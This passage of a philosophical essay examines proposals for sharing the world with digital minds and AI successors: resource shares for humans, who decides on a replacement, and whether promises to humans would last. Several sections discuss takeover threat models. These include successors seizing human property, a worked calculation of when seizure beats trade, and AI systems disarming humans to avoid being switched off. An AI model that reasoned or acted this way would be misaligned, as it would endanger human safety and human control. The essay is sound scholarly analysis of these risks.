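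An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, finds gaps in this argument. Reproducing quickly enlarges a population without making its members more efficient. Shulman and Bostrom plausibly claim that digital minds would be cheap to maintain, but offer little evidence. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good life needs a balance of different things. These objections weaken some of the nine routes, but successors would need only one.

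Under total utilitarianism, humans would then have to hand over everything and die out once they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom argue that more ordinary principles also cause problems, and give universal basic income as an example. Suppose taxes pay each of eight billion humans 100 times what a human needs to survive. One billion digital minds then join the scheme with an equal right to the income, and their number doubles every week. Within ten weeks, an equal share would be too small to keep a human alive.

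The forum essay replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. The state could therefore pay humans more because they need more.

This is right, but paying people according to need would only postpone the problem. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each mind would need 1/120 as much as a human. If the state paid everyone only what they needed to survive, the money in the example would run out in the seventeenth week instead of the tenth. No rule for dividing a fixed sum can protect humans from a population that doubles every week, so a rule that protects them would also have to limit how fast that population grows.

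Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing limits on digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same limits for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely step in. They might issue permits or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If a woman could copy herself before an election, she might have to share her one vote with the copies. We could therefore put similar limits on digital minds without treating them as inferiors.

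### All, nothing or one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the third would be about 99.99% as good as the second for a total utilitarian. They think it might be at least 90% as good as the first for humans, because digital minds could make the world so rich.

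Whether the 90% is right depends on how much people gain from extra wealth. Suppose the economy becomes a million times as large as today's, and there are still eight billion humans. Split equally among them, 0.01% of it would give each person 100 times today's average income. The table shows their well-being on two scales. On the first, well-being levels off below 100 points. (If income is m times today's average, the score is 100 × m / (m + 10).) On the second, well-being rises without limit, by 10 points for every tenfold rise in income. An average person today scores about 10 on both.

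| Policy | Income per human, compared with today's average | Human well-being if it levels off | Human well-being if each tenfold rise adds 10 points | Super-beneficiaries' well-being, as a share of the most they could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 1,000,000 times | 100 | 70 | None |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries | 100 times | 91 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

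If well-being levels off, the shared policy is 91% as good for humans as having everything, much as Shulman and Bostrom expect. If well-being keeps rising, the policy is only 43% as good. That figure would rise to 72% if the economy grew in proportion to its energy supply and used all the light of the Sun, about twenty trillion times the energy that humanity uses now. On either measure, people would still be much better off than they are today.

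The forum essay criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining the 90%, and suggests that they have something like levelling off in mind. It also notes that Bostrom was more cautious in *Astronomical Waste*, where he allowed that advanced societies might invent new ways of raising human well-being that use a lot of resources. If they did, the second measure would be more accurate.

A strict total utilitarian would not stop at giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources, but would give them the humans' 0.01% too. Suppose super-beneficiaries got 1,000 points of well-being from an average person's income today. The humans' 0.01% would give eight billion humans 91 points each if their well-being levels off as income rises, but it would give super-beneficiaries about 1,100 times as much total well-being. The shared policy therefore appeals mainly to people who are unsure which moral theory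 is right, or who want a settlement others can accept. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it on those grounds.

Someone could also defend a human share by giving each population's well-being less weight as its total grows. Suppose super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, and we count only the square root of each population's total. The best division of resources then gives humans almost exactly 0.01%. If we use the logarithm, the best division is half each. There is no obvious reason to prefer either formula, so this approach can justify some share for humans but doesn't determine how large it should be.

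### Who sets the share, and would it last?

The percentages Shulman and Bostrom chose were only an illustration. In their later paper, they tentatively mention three minimums for humans, and consider the case for each weaker than the case for the one before. The first is that everyone has access to a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman. The second is that each person gets a quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that existing humanity jointly controls a significant part of those resources, such as 10%.

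If eight billion people each received a quadrillionth, together they would have only 0.0008%, and a 10% share would be 12,500 times as large. Even the smaller share would make every person extremely rich by today's standards, since each would probably get many thousands of stars. But distant stars are no use to someone who wants to stay on her farm in Ohio. She needs that particular land, which a general percentage doesn't guarantee.

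It is hard to find a fair way to decide how much humans should keep. If humans decide before super-beneficiaries exist, super-beneficiaries have no say. If everyone votes afterwards, super-beneficiaries may have nearly all the votes. Rawls's method of choosing without knowing one's place doesn't obviously help either. If super-beneficiaries outnumbered humans by a million to one, a selfish person who didn't know which she would be might leave humans nothing.

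A fixed percentage would protect humans from growth in the number of super-beneficiaries, who would have to divide the rest among themselves, but not from growth in the human population. The Amish population of North America has recently doubled about every twenty years. If people who remained unchanged did the same, and total resources stopped growing, an average income 100 times today's would fall to today's level in about 133 years. A guaranteed amount for each person would avoid this, but every human birth would then take something from the super-beneficiaries. Although humans reproduce far more slowly than digital minds can copy themselves, people who want to limit that copying could hardly object to some limit on how fast humans may increase their own claims.

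Super-beneficiaries might accept the division more readily if their makers designed them to want it. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be permissible, and compare the humans this would protect to other minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family. One objection is that designing a mind to agree with you is not really obtaining its consent. Many of us would be troubled by parents who used genetic engineering to make their children obedient.

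Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between designing a digital mind and engineering a child to be obedient. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it may have no natural ones to leave in place. And the child might have deeper wishes that conflict with her obedience, while a digital mind could perhaps be free of such conflict. So giving successors a concern for humans need not be cruel. But having that concern doesn't mean they have agreed to a particular division, which would have to be fair on other grounds.

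### May existing people refuse to create them?

Existing people could avoid much of this conflict by never creating super-beneficiaries, just as Agar argues we should not create post-persons. But Shulman and Bostrom note that many people who value good new lives would see this as a terrible waste of the future. Shulman and Bostrom also reject the strict person-affecting view, under which we would seem to have no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

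*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* answers that one can reject the strict view and still think creating happy people is morally neutral. This seems correct. If there are going to be people in 2150, we should leave them a decent climate whoever they turn out to be, but it doesn't follow that we must also create a trillion digital minds.

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, argues that we would be obliged not to create AI super-beneficiaries. She starts from the argument that people should have fewer children because climate change threatens human survival. Super-beneficiaries would need computers, which require metals that are scarce and polluting to extract. Fulfilling a duty to keep creating more super-beneficiaries would use up materials they need to survive and damage the environment that humans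 depend on. Conklin concludes that this danger outweighs any duty to create them.

Her argument is strong against a population that grows without limit, but weaker against a small one. She thinks even a stable population would eventually exhaust these metals, but whether it would depends on how well future engineers could recycle them or find substitutes.

A better reason to refuse, or at least to wait, is that a mind capable of extraordinary happiness might also be capable of extraordinary misery. Shulman and Bostrom think any acceptable settlement must include measures to prevent the mass production of misery, even if humans have to give something up.

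Refusing to create new beings would not stop existing people from becoming super-beneficiaries. For example, a woman might upload her mind and run it a thousand times faster, and her unchanged neighbours could prevent this only by forbidding her to upload.

People who wish to remain unchanged might let someone convert on condition that she keeps the same share of resources as everyone else, even if she could do much more with a larger one. She could agree to this limit beforehand, and it would seem fair in return for the freedom to change. But if she later copied herself, the copies might be new people who had never agreed to the limit, and they would need their own resources to stay alive.

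## Who may decide on replacement, and could promises to existing people be kept?

Someone would need the authority to limit copying or set aside a share of resources for humans, and to decide whether a replacement should go ahead at all. Any promise to existing people would have to hold after humans had lost the power to enforce it.

### Who would have to agree?

A rule of unanimous consent would never bind an objector, but it leaves out infants and people who will be born during a slow replacement. Hansson found that hardly any large engineering project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, and replacement would face the same problem. If each of the eight billion people alive had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, about eight would be expected to object, and the chance of no objections would be about 0.03%.

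A majority vote avoids this. Most of us accept that a majority can impose a tax on people who voted against it, partly because the losers keep their basic rights and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. Neither reason applies to a vote to kill people or convert them by force, so no majority could authorise that. A vote to let successors take over the economy is a harder case, because it might leave everyone's rights intact but give the losers no chance to reverse it. Such a vote would also exclude children, who would live with the result for longest, and the rest of the world if only one country voted.

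The date of the vote matters too, because successors who can copy themselves could soon outvote us. If a million successors could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber eight billion humans after thirteen years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that we must either regulate the creation of such voters or change the rule of one person, one vote.

Representatives could study the question for longer than most voters can. Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, argue that altering the human species concerns everyone, so only a body that represents everyone should decide on it. They think the United Nations is the only current candidate. Their draft treaty would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. A ban puts the burden of proof on people who want to alter the species, because they would have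 to change the law first. The ban would have to be international, since scientists can move to another country.

Annas and colleagues fear that a new human species could lead to slavery or genocide, but they leave room for exceptions. For example, cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile.

However, the United Nations represents governments, and people only indirectly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, which has more than 100,000 times as many inhabitants, and citizens of some member states can't choose their government. A treaty also binds only the countries that join it. Annas and colleagues say monitoring and enforcement may be the hardest part, and leave the details open. Most of the world heard about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies in 2018, only after the first two had been born.

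The proposed treaty would not cover artificial minds, although the case for a worldwide decision is strongest when somebody wants to create a population that will compete with everyone for land and power. It also would not cover adults who upload themselves, but their right over their own bodies is a reason to leave that choice to them.

If no public body decides, individuals and companies will, and they won't need permission from people who are not customers, investors or employees. Their choices don't legally bind objectors but can bind them in practice. A man who refuses to use AI may still lose his job when his employer adopts it, and free choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. The people who build AI may also have unusual opinions about it. In a poll of American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of respondents who worked in AI or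 machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. This figure is rough because the sample probably included few such workers. Respondents overall ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should decide, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

### A demand for public support

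Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that public figures as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry had signed a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement, arranged by the campaigning organisation the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

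The first condition would rule out a deliberate handover to AI, because a system that humans could still control would not have replaced humanity. It would still allow displacement, since AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly could leave everyone else without work. The second condition doesn't specify how much support is enough, whose support counts, or what should happen if people later change their minds.

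In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains that AI developers have not asked humanity whether this is acceptable, and says the institute has. The institute's pollsters asked only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity.

### What surveys have asked

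The institute's survey is the Bryson Gillette poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. In the poll, superhuman AI meant systems that greatly exceed the best human performance in almost every mental task. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop such AI, and about 34% would accept it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

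These answers concern whether to build a technology, so they don't show how many people would let successors take humanity's place. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) lists "replacement" among respondents' top reasons against advanced AI. The word seems to refer to the risk that AI would "replace human decision-making", which 65% called a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Someone could welcome machines that make decisions and still want humanity to continue.

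Responses to the question about extinction are also hard to interpret. Sixty-six per cent thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Probably few of that 23% want humanity to end. They may think extinction is too unlikely to matter, or the question's negative wording may have confused them.

The poll question closest to enhancement was about "expanding human capabilities and consciousness". 53% of respondents considered this a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 23% considered it a bad one. The question did not mention a new kind of being or what would happen to people who declined.

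Other surveys measure fear or moral judgment. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but this prediction does not show that they would approve of it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought that we should prevent extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. More considered it uniquely bad when they imagined an extinction that caused less direct harm. People's answers about replacement would therefore probably depend on whether they pictured killing or a peaceful decline.

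*What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a call on the philosophy news site Daily Nous for participants in a survey of philosophers, raises the better questions of whether extinction would be different if a new human species replaced us, or if it were entirely voluntary. But philosophers' opinions couldn't show what the public would accept, and none of these surveys is good evidence on that. A useful survey would describe each form of replacement separately, explain what would happen to people who refused, and include people in many countries.

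### Would successors respect our property?

Suppose humanity agreed to be replaced in return for a promise that existing people could keep their homes and live comfortably. Humans could enforce this promise only while they controlled the courts and the police.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that the successors' speed makes the problem worse. If fast-thinking successors had wars, revolutions and seizures of property as often by their own clocks as humans have, one human lifetime would include far too many. Suppose human societies have one such upheaval a century and successors live a hundred times as fast. A woman with forty years left would face about forty upheavals. If she had a 90% chance of keeping her property through each, she would have about a 1.5% chance of keeping it through all forty. To have a 96% chance overall, she would need a 99.9% chance each time.

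The American economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In "Prefer Law to Values", a blog post from 2009, he imagines choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would want to know whether you could afford to live there and whether anyone would rob you, rather than compare surveys of people's values. Hanson thinks humans among far more capable machines would be like these retirees, with few skills to sell but able to live on what they owned. If the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected us, they would have a selfish reason not to take our property, because that would make their own less secure.

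An advantage of this argument is that successors don't have to love us or share our tastes. But it works only if they couldn't rob humans without endangering each other. American history suggests that a society can easily rob one group without endangering the rest. Under a law of 1887, the United States divided much of the land that Native American tribes held in common, and by 1934 tribal land had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. White farmers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. Successors could distinguish humans from themselves at least as easily. Bostrom and Shulman add that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf one without it, and it might then be able to coerce the other with little loss to itself.

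In *Eigenism* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks puts more trust in shared interests. He argues that an AI that people merely confine has no deep reason to be loyal once the confinement fails, so he would rather make human flourishing part of the AI's own self-interest. On his account, a rational agent cares about others in proportion to how much of its own identity they carry, including unusual memories and relationships. It tries to maximise the sum of c × w, where w is each individual's well-being and c is that individual's connectedness to the agent. An AI that had worked closely with a woman for twenty years would therefore have a reason of its own to protect her.

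Under the same formula, the AI might put other successors ahead of her. Suppose she has a connectedness of 0.02 and would gain 10 units from some resource, while a recent offshoot of the AI has a connectedness of 0.5 and would gain 1 unit. Helping her is worth 0.2 to the AI, and helping the offshoot is worth 0.5. People who had avoided AI all their lives, including many of those who remain unchanged, would have even weaker connections. Hanson's impersonal law might protect them better, if it held.

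### When the rent rises faster than the pension

A person could become destitute even if the law protected everything she owned. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described how in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. If machines can do a worker's job, her wage can't stay far above what the machine costs, so it falls as machines become cheaper. Machines also need energy and space, so a growing machine population raises the price of land and other scarce resources. In the worst case, people who have only their labour to sell can no longer afford to live. This resembles Thomas Malthus's fear that population would outgrow the food supply, except that the growing population consists of machines.

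Hanson could accept all this, because his retirees have property to live on. But the danger remains even for someone whose income doesn't depend on work. Suppose successors promise a woman a pension of $30,000 a year for life. She spends $12,000 on things that need a lot of land or energy, such as rent, food and heating, and $18,000 on everything else. The economy and the price of land and energy both grow by 7% a year, while automation makes everything else 3% cheaper each year. The table compares her fixed pension with one that grows with the economy.

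| Years from now | Cost of the same land and energy | Cost of everything else she buys now | Share of total cost a fixed pension covers | Share of total cost a growing pension covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12,000 | $18,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | $23,600 | $13,300 | 81% | 160% |
| 20 | $46,400 | $9,800 | 53% | 206% |
| 30 | $91,300 | $7,200 | 30% | 232% |

Halfway through the fourteenth year, land and energy alone cost more than the fixed pension. Her successors have kept their promise exactly as worded, but she can't pay for food, and cheap gadgets don't make up for that. If the pension grows with the economy instead, she can always afford her home and has more left over each year.

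Owning a home would protect her from rising rents but not from rising property taxes. If a $300,000 house, valued mostly for its land, appreciated 7% a year, it would be worth about $2.3 million after thirty years. A 1% property tax would then take nearly $23,000 of a $30,000 pension. She could sell the house and live well elsewhere, but she may have accepted the replacement only because she expected to be able to stay.

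Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could compensate workers, for example by taxing owners who gain from holding something scarce. Land suits such a tax because taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But the tax would also fall on human landowners, who would need an exemption to keep their homes. And compensation would depend on governments still wanting to pay it.

### How institutions could stop serving people

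*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why governments might stop wanting to keep promises to existing people. Companies and states serve our interests today partly because of elections and consumer choice, and partly because they can't operate without us. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to stop needing us as AI takes over the work people do.

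The process starts with jobs. A company replaces its accountants because AI is cheaper, and a competitor that keeps its accountants loses business. As this spreads, wages make up a smaller share of the economy. People then have less to spend, so companies gain less by pleasing them. More of what the economy produces goes to other companies, governments and AI systems.

Next, governments come to depend less on their citizens. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes now provide more than four fifths of US federal revenue, which gives the government a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. If most revenue came from AI companies, the government would have more reason to build power stations for them. A government with automated offices would also have less to fear from a strike, and one with an automated army would not need soldiers willing to follow its orders. In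 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass, which an automated force might not have done.

Culture could change in the same way. If AI systems write most of the news and stories and keep people company, ideas may spread because they suit those systems or their owners, even when those ideas are bad for people.

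These changes reinforce each other. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbying, which produces laws that favour automation and make the companies richer. A culture full of AI makes the result seem normal. Elections might continue throughout. The law that promised existing people a decent life could stay in force while its funding shrank a little every year, because nobody with power would lose anything by cutting that funding.

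One could object that voters would see this coming and tax or regulate AI while they still could, perhaps with advice from AI systems that worked for them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop.

Countries with oil wealth offer some evidence on both sides. Qatar's rulers get most of their revenue from oil and gas, and give citizens generous benefits but little power. Norway was already an established democracy when companies found its first big oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. So institutions built beforehand can last even when a government gains another source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, engineers and soldiers, whereas a state run by successors might not need humans for anything.

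### What could make a promise last?

The obvious remedy for the woman's fixed pension is a share that grows with the economy, but humans would have to keep that share. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people soon sold theirs for very little. Successors could likewise buy out poor humans unless the law prevented people from selling their shares. Alaska avoids this problem by investing some of its oil revenue in a public fund and paying residents a yearly dividend. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. A growing share would also protect people's income better than their power, and successors could reduce its value by moving their most profitable activities somewhere the agreement didn't cover.

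People could instead agree to a replacement in stages and keep the right to turn back. Bostrom and Shulman recommend against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the wish to reverse them. Permission for successors to expand might lapse unless humans renewed it, which would put the burden of proof on supporters, as Annas and colleagues wanted.

The timing of the reviews would have to depend on how fast the successors grow. If successors produce 0.1% of the world's output and double their production every year while human production stays the same, they will produce about half of the total after ten years. A review every ten years would come far too late, so it would be better to hold one whenever their share reached an agreed figure, such as 1%.

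Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans might keep control of what they care about without controlling AI, and might lose it through disruption even if AI gained no control. The reviewers could therefore check whether people could still feed themselves or replace a government, as well as how much successors owned.

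Turning back might still be impossible. After thirty years of automation, few people would know how to run a power grid, and it would be wrong to kill conscious successors just because humans regretted making them. Humans could at most forbid the creation of more, if the existing successors allowed it.

A constitution could prevent an ordinary majority from revoking some promises. Germany's present constitution forbids any amendment that affects its guarantee of human dignity. The previous one guaranteed property and personal freedom, but an emergency decree suspended those guarantees in February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor. Constitutional guarantees protect people only if judges and police are willing to enforce them.

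Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI might supply enforcers that never lose the willingness to enforce an agreement. People would build these "treaty bots" to carry out a permanent agreement, such as one protecting minority rights. Two sides that distrusted each other could build a treaty bot together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The less capable side could instead design the bot and let the other side inspect it, but it might not be able to design one that was good enough. Humans would be the less capable side in any bargain with advanced successors, so they would have to build the enforcers early. Building them early would also be risky, because the bots would enforce any mistakes in the agreement forever, and the same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

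In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and powerful AI systems with different goals would each have reason to strike first, because humans might switch the systems off and the systems might disarm humans to prevent it. Promising not to attack wouldn't help, because neither side could trust the other's promise. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from many small trades, and each would lose that profit by attacking.

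This gives successors a reason of their own to keep the peace, but the reason may weaken as humans have less to offer. Suppose successors gain 60 units a year from trading with humans, and they value a permanent yearly gain at twenty times its size. Trade is then worth 1,200 units to them. If seizing everything humans own would gain them 1,000, they would do better to keep trading. If the yearly gain from trade fell to 20, trade would be worth only 400, and they would do better to seize everything unless they lost at least 600 through fighting or damage to the law they rely on among themselves. Hanson argues that the damage to their law would be large.

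Property rights for AI could also speed up displacement. Successors who never aged and could work without rest would save much more than humans and could buy land with their savings. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore prevent a war but leave the woman with the fixed pension no better off, so she would need a growing share as well. Humans would have to secure both arrangements while successors still had something to gain from the bargain.
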